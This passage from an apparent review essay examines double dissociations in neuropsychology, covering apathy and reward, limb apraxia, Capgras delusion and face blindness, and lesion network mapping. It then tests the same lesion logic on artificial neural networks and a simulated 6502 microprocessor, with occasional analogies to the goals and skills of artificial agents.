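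Habib disagrees, arguing that the fault begins before action, in emotion. One of his patients, a retired police officer, never asked for food even after 24 hours without it, and ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his favourites. That looks like a loss of preference, which a broken connection to movement would not produce. Skin conductance can't settle the disagreement, because a person may sweat at the sight of a large sum without feeling anything about it. *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues, 2007) found that healthy people squeeze harder for larger sums even when they can't report how much is at stake. So neither the bodily reaction nor the extra force requires a conscious judgement of value.

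Manohar and Husain (2016), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward*, tested 19 patients with damage to the lower and middle part of the frontal lobes. Before each trial, the patients heard the maximum reward available, then had to move their eyes quickly. As a group, they showed weaker effects of reward on both eye movement speed and the pupil, which widens with arousal. In the grip study, by contrast, only the movement had stopped responding to reward. The difference fits the idea that frontal damage can impair valuation itself and basal ganglia damage can impair its use, although some of the frontal patients responded abnormally strongly to reward.

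### Whether dopamine restores the effect of reward

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man whose strokes had damaged the globus pallidus on both sides. He had lost his job and then not bothered to claim unemployment benefit. Three neurologists examined him four times and found normal strength and coordination. His IQ was normal, and he was not depressed.

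KD had to look as fast as possible at a target that appeared on the left or the right. Looking at a target on one side earned money, and faster responses earned more. Targets on the other side earned nothing. The rewarded side switched without warning every 10 to 14 trials. The table gives average reaction times in milliseconds.

| | Paying side | Other side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 206 | 219 | 13 |
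| KD before treatment | 235 | 236 | 1 |
| KD after one dose of levodopa | 211 | 238 | 27 |
| KD after 12 weeks of levodopa | 206 | 242 | 36 |
| KD on ropinirole | 183 | 208 | 25 |

Levodopa (L-dopa) raises dopamine, and ropinirole stimulates dopamine receptors directly. KD spent four weeks without medication between the two treatments, and the difference between the sides was no longer significant. On levodopa his responses to the other side had slowed slightly, so the drug did not simply make him faster. The same dose did not increase the effect of reward in healthy volunteers. On ropinirole KD found a job, and his score on an apathy scale fell from 8 out of 12 to 4, within the normal range.

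This evidence comes from one patient, KD, whom Adam and colleagues did not test on a placebo, and the task leaves room for another explanation. KD had to learn which side was rewarded before he could respond faster on that side, so a drug that helped him learn this would produce the same results. Adam and colleagues think learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the effect disappeared when he stopped the drug. But the rewarded side kept switching, so he had to relearn it many times in every session, and if he needed dopamine to do that, he would fail again without the drug. Announcing the stake before each trial, as Manohar and Husain did, would have avoided the problem.

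The recovery also does not show that KD's strokes had deprived him of dopamine. A scan showed that his dopamine neurons still reached the striatum, and the drugs may have boosted tissue that the strokes had spared, including part of the globus pallidus. Adam and colleagues do cite some support from other patients for a link between dopamine and apathy. Some people with Parkinson's became apathetic when surgery allowed their doctors to cut their dopamine medication, and ropinirole reversed their apathy.

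As with the rats, the patients may have trouble starting to act. Shugar, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) liken auto-activation deficit to the freezing that stops some people with Parkinson's mid-walk, and suggest that patients have trouble starting thoughts as well as actions without a cue. This fits the woman on the bench, but it does not predict KD's result before treatment. The target cued every eye movement and his reaction times were within the normal range, yet money did not change them.

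KD's other task is less decisive. He watched a traffic light and earned most by looking at a target just as the light turned green, so he had to prepare the movement before the signal. Healthy volunteers responded early in 42% of trials and KD in 8%. On ropinirole, his rate rose to 45% and his earnings rose from 14 to 27 pence per trial. A stronger response to money, greater ease in starting without a cue, or more willingness to risk the fine for responding before green could each explain the improvement.

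### A request also supplies a motive

An instruction gives patients both a task and a reason to do it. Scientific American suggests that spoken requests reach the frontal lobe through the language areas and so bypass the damaged basal ganglia. Other findings support the idea that effort has more than one source. In a grip experiment reported in *Why Don't You Try Harder*, emotional arousal made depressed patients squeeze harder, but the prospect of money did not.

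This doesn't affect the conclusion about skill, because someone who performs an action correctly is able to perform it, whatever prompted them. But the conclusion about goals has to be narrower, because a patient who follows an instruction can take on a goal and hold it long enough to act. The lesion seems to have removed goals that come from the patient's own valuation of the options and spared those that come from instructions. An artificial agent with equivalent damage would still pursue any target the experimenter assigned but would rarely choose one itself.

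Patients pass tests of intelligence and memory only as long as the examiner keeps urging them on, and Habib notes that in some cases prompting fails. Some skills can also be impaired. The professor did very badly on a card-sorting test in which he had to discover the rules for himself, and after 50 trials he had not found the first one. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, a case report, notes that problems with planning and control often accompany the syndrome, although some patients have none. Working out what to do without being told is partly a skill, and its loss may account for some of the inertia in patients like the professor.

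### Limb apraxia

Patients with limb apraxia have roughly the opposite problem. They understand what they are supposed to do and are strong enough to do it, but they make learned movements incorrectly. Examiners usually test for this by asking the patient to make a gesture, such as waving or miming hammering, and then to copy the examiner and use real objects. Copying matters because a patient who merely misunderstood the words should still be able to do it. The damage is most often in the left half of the brain.

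The German neurologist Hugo Liepmann described the classic case in 1900. His patient, a government official, failed when he used his right hand to pick out objects or make gestures on request, although the hand was not paralysed. When Liepmann held that hand still and made him use the left, the patient did what was asked, so he had evidently understood the requests and meant to comply. His success with the left hand is better evidence of an intact goal than a patient's own report that he is trying.

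However, a later autopsy weakened this evidence by finding damage to the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain, each of which mainly controls the opposite hand. The intention may have been available to the half that moved the left hand but never reached the half that moved the right. Other kinds of apraxia are even harder to describe as a pure loss of skill. Wolpe (2014) calls apraxia a "volitional" impairment when it occurs in corticobasal syndrome, a degenerative brain disease, and groups it with alien limb, in which a hand acts without its owner intending it.

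### Do the two syndromes form a double dissociation?

Auto-activation deficit and apraxia roughly fit the pattern of a double dissociation, because patients with auto-activation deficit can act but lack the drive to, while patients with apraxia intend to act but lack the skill. But Shallice's definition compares patients on the same two tasks. Schmidt and colleagues compared auto-activation deficit with Parkinson's disease, not apraxia, and Liepmann did not vary a reward when he studied apraxia. Combining their results means comparing grip force with gestures, in patients with different diseases examined a century apart.

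A rival explanation is that the two syndromes separate two ways of starting an action, one from an outside request and the other from the person's own situation and desires. Many patients with apraxia do better in daily life than in the clinic, and someone who can't wave on request may wave when a visitor leaves. Patients with auto-activation deficit do well on request but do little otherwise. This pattern would still be a real double dissociation, but neither syndrome would be a loss of competence. The explanation works less well for patients whose apraxia also makes them misuse a toothbrush or a knife at home, where nobody has asked them to do anything.

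A single experiment could test both groups on both functions, but the hand grip would be a poor choice because squeezing takes strength and very little learned skill. Patients with apraxia would probably pass both of Schmidt and colleagues' tasks. Experimenters could instead score how accurately patients perform a learned action, such as turning a key, and vary the pay for each attempt. If drive and skill depend on separate parts of the brain, patients with auto-activation deficit should turn the key correctly at the same rate whatever the pay, and patients with apraxia should try harder for more money but keep making mistakes. If the syndromes instead separate two ways of starting an action, patients with apraxia should make fewer mistakes when they reach for the key of their own accord than when they are told to.

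## Capgras delusion and face blindness

The patients who did not squeeze harder for money still showed a skin conductance response to it. Psychologists have also used skin conductance to study Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced someone the patient knows, usually a partner or close relative. People with this delusion can say whom a face looks like but deny that it belongs to that person.

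In *Finding the imposter* (Oxford University Press, 2016), a doctor recalls a patient who agreed that an animal had the same fur as his cat, ate from the right bowl and jumped the way his cat did, but insisted that it was a different cat. *Capgras delusion* (Ellis and Lewis, 2001) describes a British teacher who decided after a car crash that his wife had died in it and that the woman living with him was someone else. The delusion most often accompanies paranoid schizophrenia, but it can also follow a brain injury.

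### Recognition without awareness

People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, have nearly the opposite problem. They cannot recognise familiar faces, but they still know the same people by voice. When the condition begins in adulthood, the cause is usually damage to visual areas towards the back and underside of the brain.

To test whether any part of a patient's brain still distinguishes familiar faces, an experimenter applies a small voltage between electrodes on two of the patient's fingers and measures skin conductance while showing photographs of faces. Conductance peaks one to five seconds after each face appears. In healthy people, the peak is considerably higher for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones.

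In 1984 the neuropsychologist Russell Bauer adapted a lie-detection procedure, the guilty knowledge test, for a patient known as LF. In this test the examiner offers several possible answers and checks whether the true one produces the largest bodily response. LF could not consciously recognise faces he knew, but his skin responses showed that his brain was still telling them apart. Tranel and Damasio (1985), in *Knowledge without awareness*, found the same in two more patients, who had frequent and large skin responses to the faces of people they had once known and could no longer recognise, but not to unfamiliar faces. In *Non-conscious face recognition in patients with face agnosia* (1988), all four patients had larger and more frequent responses to familiar faces, although what they said did not distinguish these from unfamiliar ones.

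Psychologists call this covert recognition, and only some people with prosopagnosia have it. It is a single dissociation, so it doesn't show that recognizing a face and responding to it with sweat depend on separate systems. The damaged visual system may still send a signal that is too weak to bring a person to mind but strong enough to produce a little sweat. In that case one system does both jobs, and the skin response simply needs less signal.

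### The two-route account

Bauer preferred to explain LF with two routes from the visual areas to the limbic system, a group of structures involved in emotion. One would identify the face, and the other would register that the face matters to the viewer. In *Accounting for Delusional Misidentifications* (1990), Ellis and Young used this idea to explain Capgras delusion as a possible "mirror image" of prosopagnosia.

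In the two-route account of Capgras delusion, a man looks at his wife and the identifying route works normally, so he sees that the woman has his wife's face. The second route should add an emotional response that confirms she is familiar, but it is damaged and the response does not come. To make sense of a woman who looks exactly like his wife but feels like a stranger, he concludes that she is an impostor, or perhaps a robot.

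Ellis and Young therefore predicted, before anyone had tested it, that Capgras patients would recognise familiar faces but lack the extra skin response to them. The faint-signal explanation of prosopagnosia predicts that no such patients exist, because damage to a shared system should always remove conscious recognition first.

### Tests of the prediction

In 1997, Ellis and colleagues compared five psychiatric patients with Capgras delusion to five matched psychiatric patients without it and five healthy people. Ellis and Lewis report that both comparison groups responded more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but the Capgras patients did not.

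The Capgras patients' skin responses were low in general, which could have hidden a difference, so the researchers expressed each response as a fraction of the person's largest one. They also played a loud tone several times. The Capgras patients responded to it about as much as the healthy group did, and the response faded with repetition in both groups. A general lack of arousal is therefore unlikely to explain the findings. Psychiatric illness alone is also an unlikely explanation, because the other psychiatric patients responded normally. But the study included only five Capgras patients and doesn't show how common the pattern is.

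William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran reported a sixth case in the same year, a man who came to believe after a car accident that impostors had replaced his parents. His skin responses to familiar faces, including faces of people he knew personally, were no larger than those to strangers' faces. He accepted his parents as his parents when they telephoned, so his delusion seems to have depended on seeing their faces.

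A later patient, BP, showed that covert recognition takes more than one form. She took the skin test and two tests that detect recognition through reaction times. In one, she had to classify a name, for example as a politician's or not, while a face appeared beside it. Healthy people answer faster when the face belongs to the same category as the name, even though the task doesn't require looking at it. In the other, she saw a face and then judged whether a name was famous, which is quicker when the face and the name belong to the same person. BP performed normally on both reaction-time tests, but her skin responses did not distinguish familiar faces from unfamiliar ones. Many people with prosopagnosia also pass the reaction-time tests. Ellis and Lewis conclude that these tests probably depend on the identifying route, and that only the skin response depends on the emotional one.

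### Frontal patients without the delusion

The strongest evidence for a double dissociation comes from patients who do not have Capgras delusion. *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* (Tranel, Damasio and Damasio, 1995) reports on four people with damage on both sides to the ventromedial frontal lobes, the lower and middle part that was also damaged in Manohar and Husain's patients. All four recognised familiar faces normally, but none had a larger skin response to them than to unfamiliar ones. Together with the earlier results from prosopagnosia, this meets Shallice's definition of a double dissociation.

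| Group | Recognises familiar faces | Larger skin response to familiar faces | Believes in impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some patients with prosopagnosia | No | Yes | No |
| Capgras patients tested in 1997 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Patients with ventromedial frontal damage | Yes | No | No |

The last two rows posed a problem for Ellis and Young's account. If a missing emotional response were enough to make a wife seem like an impostor, the frontal patients should also have the delusion.

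According to the two-factor theory, which Max Coltheart and others developed, a delusion requires two impairments. The first makes a familiar person feel unfamiliar, which explains why the patient thinks of an impostor. The second leaves the patient unable to evaluate beliefs properly, which explains why the patient does not dismiss the idea. On this theory, the frontal patients have only the first impairment. They might find their families strange, but they would still reason that an exact double is far less likely than something being wrong with themselves.

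Ellis and Lewis offer another explanation, in which the frontal patients' emotional response is normal and only its connection to the sweat glands is broken. Familiar faces would then still feel familiar to the patients, who would have no odd experience to explain. Skin conductance cannot distinguish these explanations, because it can disappear while the emotional response remains. Asking the frontal patients whether their relatives seem strange to them would be more informative. A patient who says yes but rejects the idea that they are impostors would support the two-factor theory.

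The second factor also needs its own test. If researchers infer it only from the presence of a delusion, the theory fits every possible patient, because they will attribute the factor to everyone with the delusion and to no one else.

### Where the two functions separate

In these patients, face identification dissociated from affective response, the emotional reaction to a face. The two functions may still share some processing. Nora Breen and colleagues argued in 2000 that the second of Bauer's anatomical routes guides actions, and that there is no good evidence it can recognise faces. In their model, a single system compares the face with stored faces and then sends the result both to a store of knowledge about the person and to structures that produce the emotional response, especially the amygdala.

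This model explains the same patients by placing the damage at different points. LF could have had partial damage between the face system and the knowledge about people, which left enough activity to produce a skin response. In Capgras patients, the damage would lie between the face system and the emotional response. The double dissociation is therefore evidence against a single chain in which emotion needs less information than identification, but it is compatible with a shared first stage. Similarly, if two lesions in an artificial network had opposite effects, the parts that differ could be two outputs from the same upstream component.

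### Why someone might reject a spouse

Suppose we know only that a man refuses to let his wife into the house. He may have failed to recognise her, which would be a loss of competence, or he may have recognised her but stopped caring about her, which would be a change of goal. His behaviour is the same in both cases.

A recognition test rules out the first possibility, because a man with Capgras delusion could pick out his wife's photograph, while a man with prosopagnosia could not. The missing skin response doesn't show that the man with Capgras delusion has stopped caring about his wife, though researchers with only these two results would probably conclude that he had. The teacher in Ellis and Lewis's example believed his wife had died in a car accident, and he successfully sued the other driver for the distress it caused him. His discomfort with the woman at home is what we might expect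 from a man who still cared about his wife and thought this was somebody else. Hirstein and Ramachandran's patient is better evidence, because he accepted his parents whenever he could hear them without seeing them, as on the telephone. A general loss of attachment should have affected those calls too.

The affective response seems to contribute to the patient's judgement of who is in front of him, and his attachment then applies to whoever he thinks that is. The response is therefore not a direct measure of what he cares about. To test the attachment separately, the experimenter has to tell him who the person is by a route that the damage has spared, as happened by chance with the telephone. Researchers who study language models face a comparable problem when a model recognises a harmful request but does not refuse it.

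### Cases the theory does not explain

Most of this evidence comes from single patients or small groups, whom researchers may have chosen because they were unusual. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2019) reports 34 clear cases found by searching the psychiatric records of more than 120,000 people in North London. Thirty of these patients believed that an impostor had replaced a relative or partner, as the two-route account predicts. But seven named other people, and four of those seven named nobody close to them. One patient thought that impostors had replaced the population of Great Britain. A missing response to familiar faces cannot explain delusions about strangers, because strangers' faces do not normally produce that response. Similarly, in an earlier search in South London, 21 of 84 patients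 named someone other than family or a partner.

These patients may have a different disorder under the same name, so they don't refute the explanation of the more typical cases. But the original case also included delusions about strangers. Madame M, whose case Joseph Capgras and Jean Reboul-Lachaux published in 1923, believed that doubles had replaced her family and the "whole world".

The patients' own reasons give the theory little support either. The records gave a reason in only 13 of the 34 cases. Six patients pointed to a physical difference in the impostor, and two mentioned a feeling of unfamiliarity. This is weak evidence, because people can be wrong about why they believe something and a doctor's notes may omit what the patient said. In 25 cases the patient also had other delusions, which fits a general failure to evaluate beliefs but makes it harder to argue that a specific problem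 with faces started the delusion.

The two-route account also does not easily explain why patients reject so few people. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* notes that famous faces raise skin conductance too, although less than the faces of loved ones. A patient who has lost this response should therefore find celebrities strange as well. Ellis and Lewis suggest that the brain compares the emotional response it expects with the one it gets. If so, the mismatch would be greatest for a spouse, and the patient might not notice a smaller mismatch for an actor. This is plausible, but to test it, researchers would have to measure how strange different people seem to the same patient.

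### Mapping the lesions

If Capgras delusion needs two impairments, a single large lesion could easily cause both by damaging a route for emotional responses and a system for evaluating beliefs. Andrew Young told The Psychologist that when brain damage causes the delusion, the damage is usually widespread, nearly always includes part of the frontal lobes and often lies close to the regions involved in prosopagnosia.

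*Finding the imposter* (Darby and colleagues, 2017) argues that even a small lesion could cause Capgras delusion if it disrupts distant regions connected to it. The team collected 17 cases in which a brain lesion had caused Capgras delusion or a related misidentification. Most of the lesions were on the right side of the brain, but they did not all share a single location. The team then used lesion network mapping, in which they marked each lesion on a standard brain and used scans of healthy people to find other regions whose activity rose and fell with activity at that spot or moved opposite to it.

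All 17 lesion sites had such a connection with the left retrosplenial cortex, the region that responds most strongly to familiar things in other imaging studies. Sixteen were also connected in this way to an area of the right frontal cortex that responds when something violates an expectation, which Darby and colleagues treat as part of evaluating beliefs. Fifteen comparison lesions, which had caused other delusions such as paranoia or jealousy, were connected to the frontal area but not to the familiarity regions.

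This seems to be good support for the two factors, except that one lesion can disturb both. But it is only half of a dissociation. The other half would be patients whose lesions are connected to the familiarity regions but not the frontal area, and who find their relatives strange without believing they are impostors. The finding about the retrosplenial cortex is also indirect. *Rapid Eye Movements in Sleep Furnish a Unique Probe* reports that none of the 17 lesions damaged that region, and that all the correlations were negative, meaning that activity there tended to fall when activity at the lesion site rose.

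A more basic criticism concerns the method. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, noticed that studies of conditions as different as addiction, migraine and Capgras delusion had produced very similar maps, and worked out why. The healthy scans amount to a table C, in which the entry C(i, r) gives the strength of the connection between regions i and r. The map for a lesion in region i is simply row i of the table. For 17 lesions, each in a single region, the value of the combined map at region r is

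L(r) = [C(i₁, r) + C(i₂, r) + … + C(i₁₇, r)] / 17.

If the lesions are scattered around the brain, their rows are roughly a random sample of the table, so their average approaches the average of all the rows. That overall average shows which regions are well connected in anyone's brain and contains no information about the patients. With 20 to 25 scattered lesions, the correlation between the combined map and the overall average was already above 0.62. For the misidentification map of 17 lesions, the correlation was 0.65.

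A correlation of 0.65 means that the generic map accounts for about 42% of the variation in the misidentification map, which leaves room for something specific to the delusion. Darby and colleagues looked for it by comparing the delusion with other delusions. The two groups of lesions differed, so the method does not always give exactly the same answer. But van den Heuvel and colleagues argue that such tests are too easy to pass. At a commonly used threshold, a randomly placed artificial lesion counted as connected to 64% of the brain on average. Simulated groups of lesions with only slight overlap also often passed the standard combination of tests, so a difference between two groups may reflect where their lesions happened to lie.

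Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who use the method, replied that their statistical tests already deal with the overlap between maps, and van den Heuvel answered that no additional test can help while every map comes from the same table (Askham, 2026, *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). František Váša, a neuroscientist outside both groups, thinks the truth lies between the two positions. He also cites a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict stroke patients' behavioural problems from their lesions.

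Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, tried to repair lesion network mapping. They moved each set of lesions to random positions 10,000 times, keeping the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and accepted a connection only if it was stronger than the random positions would produce. For visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering, plausible regions passed this test. For migraine, with 11 lesions, no region passed. This suggests that the method can find something real in some conditions, but Cui and colleagues did not test the misidentification lesions. Until someone does, the map is weak evidence that two separate systems fail in Capgras delusion, and the skin conductance results remain the better evidence that identification and affective response can be impaired separately.

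## Lesions in systems whose workings are known

Neuropsychologists can't check what they infer about patients' brains from a double dissociation, because no one knows the brain's organisation in enough detail. Researchers can test the same reasoning on computer programs, trained networks and electronic chips, because they know much more about which parts of those systems do what.

The reasoning works well on a system with separate parts. Max Coltheart and colleagues wrote a program for reading aloud that has two routes from print to speech. One route looks up whole words, and only this route gets irregular words such as "pint" right. The other converts letters to sounds by rule, and only this route can pronounce invented words such as "slint". As Davies explains, damaging the look-up route can make the program pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint" while it still reads regular and invented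 words perfectly. Damaging the rule route can leave the program unable to read invented words without affecting how it reads real ones. But systems without a separate part for each task can also produce double dissociations.

### Two tasks that share one resource

In a hypothetical example, two tasks depend on one resource, such as the number of working neurons in a region. Patient A has mild damage and keeps 80% of the resource, while Patient B has severe damage and keeps 30%.

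| Patient | Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 95 | 80 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 45 |

Both scores fall as the resource shrinks, task 1 by 65 points and task 2 by 35. The task 1 score holds up under mild damage and then drops sharply, while the task 2 score declines more gradually. This produces what Shallice called a resource artefact, in which patient A does worse on task 2 than on task 1 and patient B does the reverse, so each looks selectively impaired on a different task.

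Shallice's stricter definition, in which each patient must beat the other on one task, excludes this explanation. Let a and b be the amounts of the resource that patients A and B have left, and let f₁ and f₂ give the scores on the two tasks. Assume that neither score ever falls when the resource increases. Then

- if A beats B on task 1, f₁(a) > f₁(b), so a > b;
- if B beats A on task 2, f₂(b) > f₂(a), so b > a.

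They can't both be true, so a single resource cannot produce the crossover, whatever the shape of the two curves. In practice, the differences between the patients must also be too large to be due to chance.

The psychologists Dunn and Kirsner proposed a related test, reversed association, in 1988. It allows for the possibility that more of a resource lowers one of the scores. If each score moves in only one direction as the resource grows, a graph of one score against the other must either rise throughout or fall throughout. Any two patients fit such a graph, so the test needs a third. Suppose patient C scores 50 on task 1 and 90 on task 2. From A to B both scores fall, but from A to C the first falls and the second rises. No single resource of this kind can account for all three patients.

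Neither test shows that any part of the system serves only one task. Suppose both tasks use parts M and N. Destroying M lowers the score on task 1 from 100 to 20 and on task 2 from 100 to 80, destroying N does the reverse, and partial damage lowers the scores proportionally. A patient who has lost half of M scores 60 on task 1 and 90 on task 2, and a patient who has lost half of N scores 90 and 60. The scores cross as Shallice required, although both tasks depend on both parts.

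A double dissociation can occur even in a system without distinct parts. Shallice's example is a pair of patients with blind spots. One can see at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, and the other shows the reverse. The cells responsible for vision at both positions belong to one continuous map of the visual field.

### Small networks and larger ones

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for double dissociations in a single small network. It had 8 inputs, 8 outputs and 16 hidden units between them. For 224 of the 256 possible inputs, the network had to copy the input. For the other 32, which began with four 1s or four 0s, it had to copy the first five digits and flip the last three. Nothing in the design reserved any units for the rule or for the exceptions. The strongest dissociations included these:

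| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking all weights equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Adding noise to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Cutting one input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Cutting another input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The effects of cutting each of the two connections form a nearly perfect double dissociation, but Bullinaria and Chater did not conclude that one connection handled the rule and the other the exceptions. The network had only twice as many hidden units as the task required, so a single unit or connection could affect many outputs without having an identifiable function of its own.

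They also ran 10,000 trials with completely random weights. In 85 of them, the difference between the two error rates was so large that their statistical test gave it a probability below 1 in 10,000, when only about one such trial was expected. An untrained network has no learned functions to separate, so these dissociations came from the task and the test. One likely reason is that similar inputs tend to go wrong together, whereas the test treats each error as independent.

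In larger networks, only single dissociations remained. Bullinaria reviews this later work in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* and explains why. Each output unit sums positive and negative contributions from the hidden units, and the total determines whether it outputs 1 or 0. In a network with 30 hidden units, a single contribution was often larger than the total, so removing it could reverse the output. This was rare with 100 hidden units, where damage removed many small contributions and moved every total gradually towards zero. Regular items reinforce one another, so training had pushed their totals furthest from zero, and the exceptions failed first. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding the small-network effect can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

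Bullinaria later produced a double dissociation in a network with 100 hidden units by making regularity and frequency compete. The network learned 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, but saw each irregular item about 30 times as often. Light damage mostly destroyed the regular items, and heavy damage mostly the irregular ones. The full crossover also required two kinds of damage, removing units and cutting connections, at carefully chosen levels. The balance between regularity and frequency is somewhat realistic, because irregular words tend to survive in a language only if people use them often.

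Random lesions can also fail to reveal separate parts in a large network. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network for arithmetic with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 that both use. If researchers remove 5 units at random, the lesion misses every division unit about a quarter of the time. If they remove 20, it does so about 3 times in 1,000, and if they remove 100, practically never. Random lesions of that size would impair both skills, which would wrongly suggest that the network has no separate parts. Lesions are more informative if units with the same function sit close together, as they may in a brain, or if researchers have some other way to choose which units to remove.

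### A reading network with two shared pathways

David Plaut's 1995 reading network is the best-known case of a double dissociation in a system without a separate part for each task. It modelled two patients with opposite problems. PW read 67% of concrete words, such as "rope", but 13% of abstract words, such as "role". CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Their scores cross, so one shared resource cannot explain them.

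Plaut's network converted the letters of 40 words into meanings, represented as sets of features. A direct pathway produced a rough version of the meaning, and a clean-up pathway refined it by feeding it back through an extra layer of clean-up units. Concrete and abstract words used both pathways, but concrete words had more features, and training made the clean-up pathway better at correcting them. Removing 20% of the connections at the start of the direct pathway therefore impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, while removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units had the opposite effect.

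*Commentary on Thomas* points out that standard neuropsychological reasoning would take this result as evidence of separate modules for abstract and concrete words. That inference would be wrong, but it would be right to infer that the network has two parts that do different jobs. Bullinaria thinks the dispute over whether this counts as modularity is largely about what "module" means. For goals and competence the distinction is more than verbal, because an agent could have two parts that each contribute, in different proportions, to both choosing a target and reaching it.

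Those results were averages. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, report that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could produce either deficit, sparing abstract words in one network and concrete words in another. The hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each, which is small by Bullinaria's standard, so the outcome may have depended on which few connections a lesion removed.

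Malharin and colleagues tried a simpler network with no hidden layer. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between letters and meanings usually affected abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units affected concrete words more in all but a few borderline cases.

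This is weaker evidence than Plaut's averages, because Malharin and colleagues counted a dissociation whenever a network's output was further from the correct meaning for one kind of word than for the other. Their result shows that opposite deficits can follow damage to one set of connections, but it doesn't show that the deficits meet Shallice's definition.

### Choosing two cases from thousands

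Neuropsychologists tend to study patients with unusually selective impairments, and a large enough population will contain some such patients by chance. Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow measured how often this happens in a single network that learned to form English plurals and past tenses. They made 13,720 lesions, each removing a random 1% of the connections. They counted a skill as spared if the network kept at least 95% of its original performance, and as impaired if it kept no more than 50%. The lesion spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones in 126 cases, and did the reverse in one.

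Someone who published that one case alongside any of the 126 would have a striking double dissociation from a network with no separate route for either kind of verb. But the chance of finding such a pair by drawing two lesioned networks at random is only

2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million.

The same pair of cases is therefore strong evidence against a single route if the researchers examined only two networks, but almost none if they searched thousands. In the earlier *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Plunkett and Patrick Juola describe such cases as the tails of a bell curve of network performance.

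Selecting cases for a specific fault doesn't always mislead. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and keeps the few with a specific video fault. The damage in these computers overlaps at the video card, which is necessary for video, whereas Plunkett and Bandelow's lesions were scattered at random.

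Researchers studying artificial networks can avoid most of this problem by reporting the results of every lesion. The relative frequency of the two dissociations is also informative. Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a single route makes one dissociation much more common than the other, as they found (126 cases to one), while separate routes should produce a more even balance.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

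*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in an early Atari games console. Engineers had already mapped all 3,510 of the chip's transistors and their connections from microscope photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and remove any transistor. After each removal, they tested whether the simulated chip could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

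| Effect of removing one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |

Some of these 385 transistors were necessary for only one game. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two removals form a complete double dissociation. This dissociation does not depend on partial damage or a small difference in scores, and anyone can repeat it.

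The chip's transistors form simple circuits that do things like add two numbers, and any program can use them. A game fails if it needs an operation that the missing transistor made impossible. If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, a neuroscientist might mistakenly conclude that it is a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording expect that we could infer little about a transistor's importance for other games from its importance for one. The lesions correctly show that the games depend on partly different transistors, but not what those transistors do.

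The researchers suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one kind of arithmetic, instead of running a whole game. Starting a game involves many operations, and the game fails to start whichever of them is broken. Tests of goals have the same problem. If removing a unit stops an agent from going to coins but not to gems, the unit may belong to a goal component, or it may help the agent recognise round yellow objects. Testing the agent on other yellow objects, and on coins of another colour, would help separate these explanations.

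### Backup strategies and effects on intact parts

Lesions can dissociate two tasks that use exactly the same parts to the same degree, if the tasks have different backups. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* compares writing on a blackboard with picking fruit. People normally do both standing up, with their dominant hand. If they injure that hand, they can no longer write properly but can pick fruit with the other. Someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit.

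| Injury | Writing on a blackboard | Picking fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant hand | Fails | Continues with the other hand |
| Legs | Continues from a chair | Fails |

The results form a complete double dissociation, so an observer who could see only the writing and the fruit might conclude that writing depends on the hand and fruit picking on the legs. To find out what each task normally uses, the observer would have to block the alternatives, for instance by tying the other hand or taking away the chair. In a network, researchers can look for a backup by damaging a second component along with the first.

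Damage can also change the behaviour of parts it does not touch. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) cites the Sprague effect as an example. A lesion in the visual cortex on one side impairs vision, and a second lesion on the opposite side, in a midbrain structure called the superior colliculus, partly restores it. The original loss of vision therefore can't be due only to the damaged cortex. A plausible explanation is that the intact colliculus was suppressing other parts that could still have supported vision.

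Zavaglia and colleagues argue that the only sure way to measure what a part contributes is to test every combination of damaged and intact parts. They summarise the results with the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It measures how much the score changes when a part joins a group of working parts, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose a system with two parts, P and Q, has these invented scores:

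| Working parts | Score |
|---|---|
| P and Q | 90 |
| P only | 85 |
| Q only | 20 |
| Neither | 60 |

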